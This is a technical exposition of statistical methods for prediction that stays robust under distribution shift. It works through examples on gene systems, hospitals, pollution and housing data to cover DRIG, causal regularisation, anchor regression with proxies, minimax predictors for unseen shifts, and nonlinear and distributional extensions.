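Some data from the new environment are often available. A hospital that wants to predict heart rates two days after admission has the covariates of all its current patients, but outcomes for only a few. Shen and colleagues propose two ways to use such data.

The first, DRIG-A, replaces the products γω_e with free non-negative numbers, one per environment. It fits these numbers so that the second moments implied by DRIG are as close as possible to those of the target. The unlabelled observations provide the covariate moments to match, and any labelled ones add the moments that involve Y.

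In the example with Y = 2X + noise, if unlabelled target data show E[X²] = 3, the target exceeds the reference value of 1 by 2. The disturbed environment exceeds it by 1.25, so DRIG-A gives that environment the number 2/1.25 = 1.6. This corresponds to γ = 3.2 and a slope of 2.17, which is the best slope for this target if the disturbance acts on X alone. Without labels, the analyst cannot tell whether the disturbance also acts on Y.

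DRIG-A has only as many free numbers as there are environments, which is too few to match twenty genes. The second method, DRIG-A+, therefore uses a whole matrix Γ_X and one number γ_Y:

b = (E_0[XXᵀ] + Γ_X Δ_XX Γ_X)⁻¹ (E_0[XY] + γ_Y Γ_X Δ_XY)

Setting Γ_X = √γ I and γ_Y = √γ recovers DRIG. The analyst instead chooses Γ_X so that the first bracket equals E[XXᵀ] in the unlabelled target data, which is possible if the target covariates vary more than the reference covariates in every direction. She then needs the labelled observations only to estimate γ_Y.

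Least squares on the target would have to estimate each covariate's covariance with Y from the same few labels. Shen and colleagues proved that DRIG-A+ has a smaller expected error than target least squares when there are enough unlabelled observations and few enough labelled ones. The theorem requires at least two covariates and sufficiently noisy products of X and Y. They do not determine the size of the gain. The advantage disappears as the number of labels grows, because DRIG-A+ can only combine the reference covariances with one direction learned from the training environments.

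Because of its extra flexibility, DRIG-A+ does not in general approach the causal coefficients as Γ_X and γ_Y grow, even where DRIG would.

### Causal regularisation

A parallel line of work started from causal Dantzig. Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, consider one undisturbed and one disturbed environment, with no disturbance of Y and no record of what caused the change. They minimise

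½ (R_1(b) + R_0(b)) + (λ/2) (R_1(b) − R_0(b))

Rearranging the terms shows that this is DRIG with two equally weighted environments and γ = 1 + λ. With λ = 0 it is least squares on both environments, and as λ grows it approaches the causal Dantzig solution, if that solution is unique. For finite λ the coefficients are well defined even if some covariates were never disturbed, whereas causal Dantzig has no unique solution in that case.

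Kania and Wit also proved error bounds for finite samples and showed that cross-validation can attain them. On gene knock-out data, the model they chose by cross-validation had a lower test error than causal Dantzig in every comparison. Kennerberg and Wit extended the method to more environments in 2023, at the same time as DRIG appeared. According to Shen and colleagues, this extension still excludes disturbances of the outcome and the hidden variables, which DRIG allows.

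Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, removed the need for a reference environment. They start from the matrix D = E_1[XXᵀ] − E_2[XXᵀ] for two arbitrary environments. If each environment is the more disturbed one in some direction, D has both positive and negative eigenvalues. They replace each eigenvalue by its absolute value, which gives a matrix |D|, and minimise

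½ (R_1(b) + R_2(b)) + (γ/2) (b − b*)ᵀ |D| (b − b*)

where b* solves the causal Dantzig equation. Here γ = 0 is pooled least squares.

In the example with two confounded genes, D has diagonal entries 1 and −1, |D| is the identity matrix and b* = 0. Both slopes become 1/(3.5 + γ/2), which is 1/6 for γ = 5, whereas DRIG's slopes stayed at 0.29. The guarantee for γ = 5 covers added noise of variance 3 in both genes. With that noise, the new slopes have an error of 1.67, compared with 1.84 for pooled least squares and 2 for the causal coefficients.

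The theorem requires only finite second moments and that a solution b* exists. The objective equals the largest risk over all distributions whose second-moment matrix lies below a bound computed from the two environments. The relationships may be nonlinear, and Berarducci and colleagues include an example in which X₂ is an effect of Y in one environment and a cause of Y in the other. Because it assumes so little, the theorem does not connect this set of distributions to disturbances that might actually occur. In the linear causal model, the set includes a stronger version of the same intervention once γ is large enough. Without a causal model, a new environment can have almost any second moments, so the analyst has to assume that they fall below the bound.

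If the matrix D is invertible, the limit for large γ is causal under two conditions that are weaker than invariance of the whole conditional distribution. First, the mean of Y given its causes must be the same linear function in all environments. Second, E[X r] must be the same in all environments, where r is the error of the causal coefficients. The second condition alone is enough, because setting the difference in E[X r] between two environments to zero gives the causal Dantzig equation. A hidden confounder normally violates the first condition. In the gene system, for example, the mean of Y given X is not X, because a high X also indicates a high H.

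Berarducci and colleagues compare their method with anchor regression on a chain in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. One environment disturbs X₁ and the other X₂. Their method's coefficients approach the causal values, 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, but anchor regression's do not, because requiring equal mean errors in the two environments gives only one equation for two unknown coefficients.

They choose γ by cross-validation, using only the held-out value of the penalty. This rule measures how close the coefficients are to the limit b*, and without sampling error it would always select the largest γ. In two of their simulations it selected 30, the largest value they tried. The rule therefore protects against a badly estimated limit, but it does not account for the size of future disturbances.

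Their test on human retinal cells gave mixed results. They predicted the activity of one gene from nine others, training on 11,485 undisturbed cells and 1,120 cells in which one of four predictor genes had been targeted. The test data came from 417 other interventions. With all the training cells, cross-validation gave γ = 1.93, and pooled least squares had a smaller error than causal regularisation in about 75% of the test environments, mostly by a small margin. With only 100 cells from each training environment, cross-validation gave γ = 0.28, and causal regularisation did better in about 77% and reduced some of the largest errors. By an approximate classification, the guarantee did not cover more than half of the test environments in the full-sample analysis.

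## Shifts that training data measure badly or never show

Anchor regression and DRIG both learn the shape of their robustness set from the training data. If the analyst has only a noisy measurement of the anchor, the fitted model covers smaller shifts than the same penalty weight would cover with an exact measurement. The method can also fail if the next environment disturbs a variable that no training environment disturbed. Averaging over the worst environments does not solve this second problem, because it helps only with shifts that appear in the data, even if rarely.

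### A noisy proxy for the anchor

Suppose the laboratory in the gene system has lost its batch labels A, but it added a control substance to every sample. The reading of this substance, W = A + ε_W, is a proxy for the anchor A, where the noise ε_W is independent of everything else. Oberst, Thams and colleagues study anchor regression with a proxy in place of A in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021).

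The mean squared projected residual on W is E[rW]²/E[W²]. The noise does not change the numerator, because E[rW] = E[rA] = 1 − b, but it raises the denominator from 1 to 1 + Var(ε_W). The penalty therefore shrinks by the factor

ρ = 1 / (1 + Var(ε_W))

which is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the anchor, also known as its reliability. Anchor regression with W and penalty weight γ is the same as anchor regression with A and the smaller weight 1 + (γ − 1)ρ. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, ρ is 1/2, and γ = 5 covers shifts up to t² = 3 instead of 5.

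| Reliability ρ | Shifts covered at γ = 5 | Slope | Worst-case risk the analyst computes | Actual error at t = √5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | t² ≤ 5 | 1.29 | 4.43 | 4.43 |
| 1/2 | t² ≤ 3 | 1.40 | 4.20 | 4.52 |
| 1/5 | t² ≤ 1.8 | 1.53 | 3.95 | 4.83 |
| 0 (only noise) | t² ≤ 1 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 5.44 |

The noise makes the model less robust and makes it look safer than it is, because the computed risk falls as the actual error rises.

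For several anchors, Oberst and colleagues prove that the objective equals the worst-case risk over all interventions that set the anchors to a value ν with

E[ννᵀ] ⪯ E[AAᵀ] + (γ − 1) Ω, where Ω = E[AWᵀ] E[WWᵀ]⁻¹ E[WAᵀ]

Ω is the part of the anchors' covariance that the proxies explain linearly. For γ above 1, the robustness set defined using Ω contains the least-squares set and lies inside the set that the true anchors would give.

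Measurement noise in the proxies W does not affect the solution in the limit of very large γ. If the proxies respond to every direction of the anchors A, the prediction error is uncorrelated with W exactly when it is uncorrelated with A, so two-stage least squares with W still gives the causal slope of 1. Noise is therefore a problem mainly for an analyst who wants protection against shifts of a particular size.

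If she knows ρ and has a single anchor, she can correct for the noise by raising the penalty weight to 1 + (γ − 1)/ρ, which is 9 in the example. With several anchors, a single penalty weight usually can't correct for the noise in all of them. Suppose two independent anchors of variance 1 have proxies with reliabilities 0.9 and 0.3. To cover squared shifts up to 5 in the second direction, she needs a penalty weight of about 14.3, which also covers squared shifts up to 13 in the first. The model then loses accuracy by protecting against larger shifts in the first direction than she needs.

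The data generally do not determine ρ either. Oberst and colleagues give an example in which X, Y and W each have variance 9, and the covariances are 3 for X and Y, 1 for X and W, and 2 for Y and W. Every reliability ρ from 0.06 to 1 is compatible with these numbers. For γ = 6, anchor regression with the true anchor would return a slope of 0.43 if ρ = 1 and 1.18 if ρ = 0.06. In a simulation, they assumed a reliability of 0.4 regardless of the true value. When the proxy was noisier than assumed, the computed worst-case risk was too low.

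### What a second proxy recovers

A second reading Z = A + ε_Z solves the problem if its noise is independent of the noise in W. Oberst and colleagues replace the penalty on the projected residual with

E[rW] E[ZW]⁻¹ E[Zr]

In the gene system, E[ZW] = 1 because the two noise terms are uncorrelated and only the shared anchor contributes. The penalty is therefore (1 − b)², the same as with A itself. The scale of the readings does not matter, because if W responded twice as strongly to the batch, E[rW] and E[ZW] would both double and the factor would cancel. The paper proves that this objective has the same robustness set as anchor regression with the true anchors, even though ρ never appears in it.

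The theorem requires each proxy to have as many readings as there are anchors and to respond to every direction of the anchors. If W measures only the first anchor and Z only the second, the pair works like one two-dimensional proxy, and the reliabilities remain unknown. The noise in the two proxies must also be independent. If both readings come from the same machine, and each has a noise variance of 1, half of which is shared, then E[ZW] is 1.5 and γ = 5 acts like γ = 3.7.

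In simulations with three anchors, two-proxy regression matched the median test error of anchor regression at every noise level, while one-proxy regression approached least squares as the noise grew. The comparison uses medians because E[ZW] is hard to estimate from 150 observations with very noisy proxies, and extreme outliers would have dominated the mean.

Uneven noise can also change which covariates a model relies on. In another simulation, one group of anchors acted on the causes of Y and another on its effects, and the proxies for the second group were much noisier. The effects of Y then looked more stable than they were, so the one-proxy model gave them more weight than the two-proxy model did.

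### Building in what is known about the coming shift

Anchor regression centres its robustness set on the training average and stretches it by the same factor in all directions. An analyst may know more than that. *Targeted anchor regression*, from the same paper, lets her state a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ for the future anchors. It chooses the coefficients b and an intercept α to minimise

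E[r²] + cᵀ(Σ − E[AAᵀ])c + (cᵀμ − α)²

where c contains the coefficients from regressing r = Y − Xᵀb on the anchors. This is the expected squared error if the anchors have the stated mean and covariance. The same solution minimises the worst-case risk over all anchor values μ + δ with E[δδᵀ] ⪯ Σ. Setting μ = 0 and Σ = γE[AAᵀ] gives ordinary anchor regression.

Suppose the analyst expects the next batch to raise X by between 1.5 and 2.5, so that μ = 2 and Σ = 0.5² = 0.25. The slope is then 1 + 2/(2 + 0.25) = 1.89 and the intercept is −1.78. The intercept corrects for the mean shift, so the slope has to be adjusted only for the uncertainty around that mean. The largest error over the expected range is 3.22. Anchor regression needs γ = 6.25 to cover a shift of 2.5, and its error at that shift is 4.52.

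If the analyst expects the wrong shift, the targeted model can have a larger error than anchor regression. When no shift occurs, its error is 6.19, compared with 4.15 for anchor regression. When the batch lowers X by 2 instead, the errors are 15.67 and 4.38. With a single noisy proxy, the analyst also corrects too little. If only the mean changes, the intercept is ρ times its correct size, and using two proxies again removes the error.

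Oberst and colleagues tested the methods on hourly readings of fine-particle pollution from five Chinese cities. They predicted the logarithm of the concentration from weather variables, training on three seasons and testing on the fourth, which gave 20 combinations of city and test season. They used temperature as the proxy, so it was not available for prediction. Cross-validation on the training seasons selected γ = 1, which is least squares, in 11 cases and the largest value allowed, 41, in the other nine, which are the cases in the table. The noisy copies of temperature have a reliability of 0.9.

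| Method | Mean squared error | Cases better than least squares | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.537 | – | – | – |
| Least squares, test season's mean temperature plugged in | 0.569 | 4 | 0.072 | 0.150 |
| Anchor regression, temperature | 0.531 | 6 | 0.041 | 0.006 |
| Targeted, temperature | 0.525 | 8 | 0.061 | 0.001 |
| Targeted, one noisy copy | 0.529 | 8 | 0.038 | 0.001 |
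| Targeted, two noisy copies | 0.526 | 7 | 0.059 | 0.001 |

Over all 20 cases, the error is 0.457 for least squares, 0.454 for anchor regression and 0.450 for the targeted version, which also uses the mean and variance of temperature in the test season. The gains over least squares are about 1% and 2%. Plugging in only the mean temperature did worse than least squares on average. This amounts to targeting with Σ = 0, which treats the shift as known exactly. Allowing for the spread in temperature seems to matter more here than correcting for measurement noise, although a reliability of 0.9 leaves little noise to correct.

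### A direction that is absent from training

If the anchors vary in a direction that the proxies do not record, the model keeps the guarantee of least squares there and covers shifts up to their training size. If nothing varied in that direction during training, there is no such guarantee. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask how well any method can do in this situation. Their model is

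X = δ + η, Y = Xᵀβ + ξ

where the shift δ differs between environments and hidden confounders may correlate the noise terms η and ξ. Only the covariates shift, never Y or the confounders. As with causal Dantzig, the differences between environments determine the causal coefficients β only in directions in which δ varied.

To see what this means, add a second gene to the gene system. Its activity X₂ has variance 1, is independent of X and H, and never shifts in training. In the data, Y is one unit higher when X₂ is one unit higher. At least three systems produce exactly these data, where K is a hidden gene and X₂ = K in training:

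- Y = X + 2H + X₂ + ε_Y
- Y = X + 2H + K + ε_Y
- Y = X + 2H − X₂ + 2K + ε_Y

The causal coefficient β₂ of the second gene is 1, 0 and −1 respectively. If an experimenter shifts X₂ by u, a model with slope b₂ for this gene has the additional error

(1 − b₂)² + (β₂ − b₂)²u²

With the least-squares slope, b₂ = 1, the additional error is 0, u² or 4u², and no amount of training data can determine which. The worst-case risk over such shifts, which Kostin and colleagues call the robust risk, is then only partially identifiable, meaning that the data narrow it to a set of values instead of a single number.

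Anchor regression and DRIG avoid this difficulty by excluding such shifts from their robustness sets, so the worst-case risk over those sets is identifiable even if β is not.

### The worst case over all consistent models

Kostin and colleagues take the maximum twice, over the shifts in the robustness set and over all models that could have produced the training data. Without further assumptions this maximum is infinite, since β₂ could be arbitrarily large. They therefore assume a bound on the length of β. After subtracting the part that the data identify, this leaves a bound C on the length of the unidentified part. The maximum is then

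γ′(C + ‖Rᵀb‖)² + γ(β_S − b)ᵀM(β_S − b) + R₀(b)

Here β_S is the identified part of β, M is the average squared training shift and R₀(b) is the error in the undisturbed environment. The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unseen directions of the future shift, and γ′ is its largest squared size in those directions. The last two terms are the anchor regression objective. The first term is new and accounts for the unseen shift, which adds γ′ times the squared distance between the true and fitted coefficients in the unseen directions. In the least favourable model, the true coefficients point the opposite way from the fitted ones in those directions, so the distance is the sum of their lengths.

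The new term is at least γ′C² for every b. No method can therefore guarantee an error below γ′C² plus the smallest value of the anchor objective, and this bound grows linearly with γ′. Once γ′ is large enough, the minimax predictor minimises the anchor objective subject to Rᵀb = 0, so it does not use the covariates in the unseen directions. Kostin and colleagues call this abstaining. For smaller γ′, the predictor shrinks the coefficients in those directions only part of the way to zero.

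In the example with two genes, let C = 1, so that β₂ lies between −1 and 1, and let u² now be the bound on the squared shift of X₂. The minimax slope for the second gene is

b₂ = (1 − u²)/(1 + u²) for u² below 1, and 0 above

The batches carry no information about X₂, so anchor regression and least squares both give it a slope of 1. The table shows the worst case for shifts of the first gene up to t² = 5.

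| Bound u² | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Minimax predictor | Advantage of anchor regression over least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 4.43 | 19% |
| 0.25 | 6.44 | 5.43 | 5.23 | 16% |
| 1 | 9.44 | 8.43 | 6.43 | 11% |
| 4 | 21.44 | 20.43 | 9.43 | 5% |

Anchor regression keeps its absolute advantage of about 1, but this matters less as the unseen shift grows. Kostin and colleagues prove that the risks of both methods rise in proportion to γ′, at the rate (C + ‖Rᵀb‖)², which is 4 here. The minimax predictor's risk eventually rises at the rate C² = 1. Anchor regression is close to optimal for very small unseen shifts.

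The minimax answer depends on C, which the analyst must choose. In the example, the predictor stops using the second gene once u² reaches 1/C. With C = 4, this happens at a shift of 0.5, even if that gene is a cause of Y. A cautious choice of C can therefore exclude a useful covariate.

### When anchor regression does worse than least squares

If the covariates are correlated, anchor regression can even lose its absolute advantage. Suppose the second gene has no effect on Y but is a marker of the hidden confounder H, with X₂ = H + ε₂ and Var(ε₂) = 1. Least squares gives the two genes slopes of 1.40 and 0.80. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.15 and 0.92, and both slopes approach 1 as γ grows. The penalty moves weight from the gene that shifted in training to the marker, which did not shift.

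If both genes shift, the shifts are uncorrelated, and the first gene's squared shift averages 5, then least squares has an error of 3.24 + 0.64u² and anchor regression has an error of 2.85 + 0.85u². Least squares has the lower error when u² exceeds about 1.9.

### Simulated and real comparisons

Kostin and colleagues simulated 15 covariates in one undisturbed environment and six others, each with a mean shift in a different random direction. They chose the least favourable causal coefficients in the unseen directions. When the test shifts stayed within the six training directions, the error of least squares rose steadily with shift size, while the errors of anchor regression and the minimax predictor levelled off. They then fixed the strength of the seen shifts at γ = 40 and added shifts in two new directions, with strength γ′ between 0 and 2. All errors now rose linearly, on a plot whose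 error axis runs to 15 instead of the earlier 1.25. The errors of least squares and anchor regression rose much faster than the minimax predictor's, though the minimax predictor had the advantage of being given the true γ′.

Their real data came from single human cells in which experimenters had knocked down one gene at a time. They took 28 genes that were always active in undisturbed cells and predicted each from the three genes most strongly associated with it. Each training set contained 10,691 undisturbed cells and only 20 cells in which one of the three predictor genes had been knocked down. In the test sets, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from knockdowns of the other two predictors, and the rest were new cells from the same knockdown as in training. They varied the strength of the shift by keeping only the test cells closest to the undisturbed mean, from the nearest 10% to the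 nearest 90%.

Without unseen knockdowns, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. When 33% of the cells were unseen, both already did worse than least squares, and they fell further behind the minimax predictor as that share grew. The minimax predictor's error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the other methods' errors rose. The curves are averages over 84 combinations of target and training knockdown, on a scale from 0.1 to 0.5.

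These results agree with the theory, but two design choices limit what they show about the individual methods. Anchor regression and DRIG both used γ = 50, and a smaller weight would have kept them closer to least squares. The comparison also left out ridge regression, so part of the minimax predictor's success may come from shrinkage alone.

### What would restore identification

The most direct remedy is another experiment. If the laboratory shifts the second gene even slightly in one training environment, it can estimate β₂ from the change in the mean of Y, given enough cells. Kostin and colleagues suggest using their method to choose such experiments, by finding the consistent model under which the current predictor would perform worst and then intervening where the predictor's error under that model would be largest.

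Covariates from the new environment, without outcomes, show the size and direction of the shift but not how Y responds, so all three versions of the two-gene system remain possible. We can distinguish them using outcomes from that environment.

Knowledge of the causal structure can replace an experiment. If the analyst can rule out a hidden confounder of the second gene and Y, the least-squares slope of 1 must be causal, which leaves only the first of the three systems. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) treats the general problem. It starts from a causal diagram that marks which mechanisms may differ between environments, and computes bounds on a classifier's error in a new environment. In one of its examples, the classifier that uses only the direct causes has an error of 20% in every environment, while another classifier, neither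 causal nor the best on the training data, is nearly optimal in all of them. A diagram often narrows the range of possible risks without reducing it to a single value, and its missing arrows are assumptions that the training data may be unable to confirm.

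## The anchor penalty with nonlinear models and other outcomes

The guarantees so far apply to linear predictors of a numerical outcome. Analysts often prefer decision trees or neural networks, and many outcomes are yes-or-no answers, ordered grades or measurements with an upper limit. The anchor penalty extends easily to these cases because it requires only some measure of prediction error and a record of the anchors, but the robustness set is much harder to extend.

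### Where the linear proof breaks

For any function f, let r = Y − f(X). An analyst can minimise the same objective as before, which one can also write as

E[r²] + (γ − 1) E[(P_A r)²]

The linear proof starts from the fact that the error under a shift v is wᵀ(ε + v), with the same vector w for every shift. This fails if f is nonlinear, because the effect of a shift in X on the prediction then depends on the value of X before the shift. It also fails if f is linear but the structural equations are nonlinear.

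In the gene system of the earlier sections with normal noise, the predictor f(X) = X + 0.1(X² − 3) has zero mean error in both batches, because X² averages 3 in each. The anchor objective is therefore 5.16 for every γ. But the mean squared error is 5.96 in the batch with A = −1 and 7.43 after a shift of −√5, so the objective is no longer the worst-case risk, which would limit the error to 5.16 under shifts of any size. The mean error after a shift of t is −0.1(t² − 1), which is zero at the two training shifts but not at other shift sizes, and the variance of the error also changes with the shift. Minimizing the anchor objective would not select this predictor, since the objective is lower without the quadratic term. But the linear guarantee relied on the objective equaling the worst-case risk for every linear predictor, and that equality fails for this nonlinear one.

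A weaker result still holds for very large γ. Bühlmann considered predictors whose errors are uncorrelated with the anchors. If their mean error given the anchors is linear in the anchors, it stays the same whatever values an intervention gives the anchors. With environment labels as anchors, the linearity condition holds automatically, but the result then covers only the observed environments and mixtures of them. The quadratic predictor meets the condition at A = ±1, but its mean error is −0.4 at t = √5.

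### Kernel anchor regression

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two data points are and implicitly turns each point into a long list of features, such as powers and products of the covariates. A model that is linear in these features can be a very flexible function of the covariates. Shi and Xu (2023) replaced both the covariates and the anchors with such features in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Effects via Kernel Anchor Regression*.

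Like the linear algorithm, theirs regresses the covariate features and the outcome separately on the anchor features, then runs a third regression on the transformed data. Each regression includes a ridge penalty to keep it from fitting the noise. One version uses a separate sample for each regression, and another uses one sample for the first two and a second sample for the third.

For the version with three samples, Shi and Xu proved that the estimate converges to the population solution. They assume bounded kernels and outcomes, and conditional means that belong to the kernel's space of functions and are smooth enough. With m observations in the last regression, the excess error falls at the rate

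m^(−bc/(bc + 1))

where c, at most 2, measures the smoothness of the solution and a larger b means that the features have fewer effective dimensions. For b = c = 2 the rate is m^(−4/5). The theorem then requires the sample for the covariate features to grow at least as fast as m^3.6, even in the smoothest case it allows. Their main simulation used samples of 250, 250 and 200, so the theorem says little about its accuracy.

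They also list conditions under which the method recovers the causal effect, assuming structural equations that are linear in the features. As in the linear case, γ = 0 recovers it if there is no hidden confounder, the limit of large γ recovers it if the instruments are valid, and every γ recovers it if both conditions hold. They add a case in which the confounder and the anchors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and the two biases cancel at one particular γ.

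In the linear gene system, for example, if the batch also adds −0.5A to Y, the slope is (4 + 0.5γ)/(2 + γ), which equals the causal value of 1 at γ = 4. The analyst cannot find this γ from the data, because it depends on the hidden confounder.

None of these theorems gives a robustness set, and Shi and Xu leave the theory of generalisation to later work. The linear proof applies, with features in place of covariates, if the structural equations are linear in known features and a disturbance adds a fixed amount to each feature. Real disturbances rarely act like this. For example, shifting X by 1 changes X² by 2X + 1, which depends on the sample's value of X.

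The evidence on new distributions comes from two small tests. In a simulation, Shi and Xu trained on samples with a negative anchor, tested on the rest, and then swapped the two halves. The three-sample version had the lowest error of nine methods. They also used data on 1,000 people from a US survey to predict medical spending from the amount people smoked, training on men and testing on women. Both versions did better than the other kernel methods and linear anchor regression. The anchor was the age at which a person last smoked, but the shift was between the sexes, so the test did not involve a stronger anchor shift. Illness can also make people stop smoking, in which case the system influences the anchor.

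### Anchor boosting

Boosting builds a predictor as a sum of many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the remaining error. Bühlmann had proposed a version with the anchor penalty, and Londschien and colleagues developed it into a fast algorithm. They start from the mean outcome and repeat three steps:

1. Compute a target for every observation. With environment labels, this is its own error plus γ − 1 times the mean error of its environment.
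2. Fit a small tree to these targets, which divides the observations into groups called leaves.
3. Recompute the values in all leaves together so that they minimise the anchor objective, and add a tenth of the resulting tree to the predictor.

Suppose a patient's outcome is 0.2 above its prediction, and outcomes at the same hospital average 0.5 above their predictions. With γ = 5, the target is 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.2, so tree fitting mostly favors splits that separate hospitals with high errors from hospitals with low ones.

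Ordinary boosting for squared error gives each leaf the mean target of its own observations. The third step instead sets the leaf values jointly, because raising the prediction in one leaf changes the mean error of every hospital with patients in that leaf, which changes the best values for the other leaves. Averaging the targets also makes the steps too large. In a tree with a single leaf, the average target is γ times the mean error, so at γ = 50 even a tenth of it is five times the step needed. Londschien and colleagues first tried averaging and needed much smaller steps. For γ of 50 or more, the algorithm diverged even when they added only a thousandth of each tree. With the joint update, they could train 1,000 trees on a million observations with 100 covariates in about a minute or less on a 32-core machine.

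The anchor boosting paper states that the method has no robustness guarantee, apart from a preliminary result for infinite γ. It argues for using trees under shift because a tree predicts a constant outside the range of its training data, so its predictions cannot become extreme. These cautious predictions are not robust in the sense of the linear theory. In the gene system, shifting X by 10 also raises Y by 10, but the tree's prediction stays near the highest values seen in training. Its error therefore grows with the square of the shift, while the causal slope's error stays at 5. The support for anchor boosting is therefore empirical and comes mainly from intensive-care data, where it lowered the error by about 1 to 3% at some of the new hospitals.

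### Neural networks and small batches

One can add the same penalty to a neural network's loss. However, the penalty depends on each environment's mean error, and networks learn from small random batches. A batch of 32 patients from eight hospitals has about four patients per hospital. By the earlier formula for the bias in small groups, γ = 5 then has an effective value of 2.5, and the effective value never exceeds 4 for any γ. A larger dataset does not help if the batches stay the same size.

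In the taxi test, Londschien dealt with this by using larger batches and a bias correction. With 32 trips from each of 261 zones, each training step needs 8,352 trips. Another remedy is to split each environment's share of the batch in half and multiply the mean errors of the two halves. The random errors of the halves are independent, so the product is right on average, although it can be negative in a single batch. Both corrections remove the bias but leave the noise. They make the network minimise the intended objective, but whether that objective protects networks of this kind against larger shifts has to be tested in experiments.

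### Extra training examples from the anchor transformation

*Anchor Data Augmentation* (2023) applies the transformation from anchor regression to the data at several values of γ and uses the modified copies as additional training examples for flexible models. In its simplest form, the transformation adds to each covariate and the outcome (√γ − 1) times its group mean.

For a linear model, the squared error on each copy is the anchor objective for its γ, so training on copies with γ = 1, 4 and 10 is the same as anchor regression with their average, γ = 5. If the relationship is curved, the new examples can be wrong. Suppose Y = X² exactly, and a group contains the points (1, 1) and (3, 9), with mean (2, 5). For γ = 4 the transformation gives (3, 6) and (5, 14), although the true outcomes at 3 and 5 are 9 and 25. A model that fits these examples learns a curve that is too flat. Dividing both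 coordinates by √γ moves the points to (1.5, 3) and (2.5, 7), much closer to the true outcomes of 2.25 and 6.25. But these points lie between the original examples and their mean, so they no longer represent a larger shift. The linear theorem does not cover a network trained on either kind of example, so the only support for training one this way is empirical.

### Ordered, censored and binary outcomes

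For many outcomes the difference Y − f(X) is not a sensible error. The outcome may be a grade from 1 to 10, or a house price that the data record only as "50,000 dollars or more". Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021), in *Distributional Anchor Regression*, handled such cases by predicting the whole distribution of Y with a transformation model,

P(Y ≤ y | X = x) = F(h(y) − xᵀβ)

F is a fixed distribution function, such as the normal or the logistic, and h is an increasing function that the analyst estimates. If h is linear and F is normal, the model is linear regression with normal errors. A flexible h allows skewed outcomes, and a step function allows ordered categories. If an outcome is censored, so that only its range is known, the likelihood uses the probability of that range.

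In place of the prediction error, they use the score residual. One adds an extra constant −α inside F and takes the derivative of the observation's log-likelihood with respect to α at α = 0. The result measures how much the observation "wants" a higher or lower prediction. For normal linear regression it is the usual error divided by its standard deviation. For the logistic F, their formulas for exact, censored and ordered outcomes all reduce to one rule:

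score residual = predicted probability of a lower outcome − predicted probability of a higher outcome

For a binary outcome with predicted probability p, the residual is 1 − p if the event happens and −p if it does not. For example, if the model gives a 20% chance that a house will sell for 50,000 dollars or more, and it does, the residual is 0.8.

Distributional anchor regression minimises

average negative log-likelihood + ξ × mean squared projection of the score residuals on the anchors

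For normal linear regression with constant variance, this is ordinary anchor regression with ξ = (γ − 1)/2.

In an example with a binary outcome, two hospitals of equal size treat the same disease. Half of the patients in each are severe cases, but neither hospital records severity. The risk of death is 20% for mild cases and 60% for severe ones, and a drug lowers either risk by 10 percentage points. The first hospital gives the drug to 10% of mild cases and 40% of severe ones, and the second gives it to 60% and 90%. The model predicts death using only whether the patient received the drug, and the hospital is the anchor.

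| Penalty weight ξ | Predicted risk without the drug | Predicted risk with the drug | Mean score residual, first and second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.0% | 36.0% | +0.030, −0.030 |
| 10 | 37.2% | 32.8% | +0.014, −0.014 |
| ∞ | 40.0% | 30.0% | 0, 0 |

Without the penalty, the drug looks slightly harmful, because severely ill patients receive it more often. The first hospital then has more deaths than the model predicts, and the second has fewer. To remove these differences, the model must predict a lower risk of death with the drug than without it. In a third hospital that treats everybody, 30% of patients die. The model with infinite ξ predicts this rate, while the unpenalised model predicts 36%. However, the model with infinite ξ fits the first two hospitals less well, because 36% of treated patients there die.

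The limit equals the causal effect here because the model has a separate risk for each value of its only covariate and the drug lowers the risk equally for everyone. The two are not equal in general. In one simulation by Kook and colleagues, a strong penalty gave a biased estimate of the true coefficient, 0.3, even though the anchor was a valid instrument. They also extend Bühlmann's result, proving that if the mean score residual is linear in the anchors, it does not depend on them when ξ is infinite. Their theorem does not cover the variance of the residuals or the likelihood, and it gives no robustness set for finite ξ.

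The real-data example used housing prices in 506 census tracts around Boston, with the town as the anchor, and left out one of the 92 towns at a time. Values of ξ between 1 and 10 improved predictions for the three hardest places to predict, Beacon Hill, Back Bay and North End, and worsened them for most of the others, as one would expect. But a town has only five or six tracts on average, so the penalty also responds to a lot of noise. The gain also shrank slightly when the model accounted for the censoring of prices at 50,000 dollars, which suggests that part of the gain came from compensating for a misspecified model.

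In simulations with an ordered outcome, the anchor penalty helped when the test shift was larger than the training shifts and hurt otherwise.

Londschien and colleagues use score residuals for boosting with binary outcomes. They replace the logistic function with the normal distribution function (the probit model) because they want a convex loss, which makes the joint update of the leaves stable. With the logistic function, the penalised loss of a single patient stops being convex once γ exceeds 2. The probit loss of a single patient is convex, as they say, but the loss of a group need not be. For example, the loss can curve downwards at γ = 5 if a group contains one patient with the event and one without, and the model is very wrong about the patient without it.

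### Several outcomes at once

A climate scientist may want to predict the temperature in hundreds of places at once. Durand, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Robustness for Multivariate Analysis via Causal Regularisation*, asked which methods for several outcomes can use the anchor penalty without losing the guarantee. They keep the linear causal model, so the covariance matrix of X and Y after a disturbance is at most

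Σ + (γ − 1) Σ_A

in the matrix ordering used throughout, where Σ is the training covariance matrix and Σ_A is the part of it that the anchors explain. Their theorem concerns losses of the form ℓ(Σ), where ℓ is a linear function of the covariance matrix. It states that the worst-case loss over the robustness set of anchor regression is ℓ(Σ) + (γ − 1) ℓ(Σ_A).

In addition to linearity, the guarantee requires that the loss never fall when the covariance matrix grows, or equivalently that ℓ be nonnegative for every covariance matrix. Squared error satisfies this, so the guarantee holds for linear regression with several outcomes, reduced-rank regression and orthonormalised partial least squares. The last two force the predictions to depend on a few combinations of the covariates.

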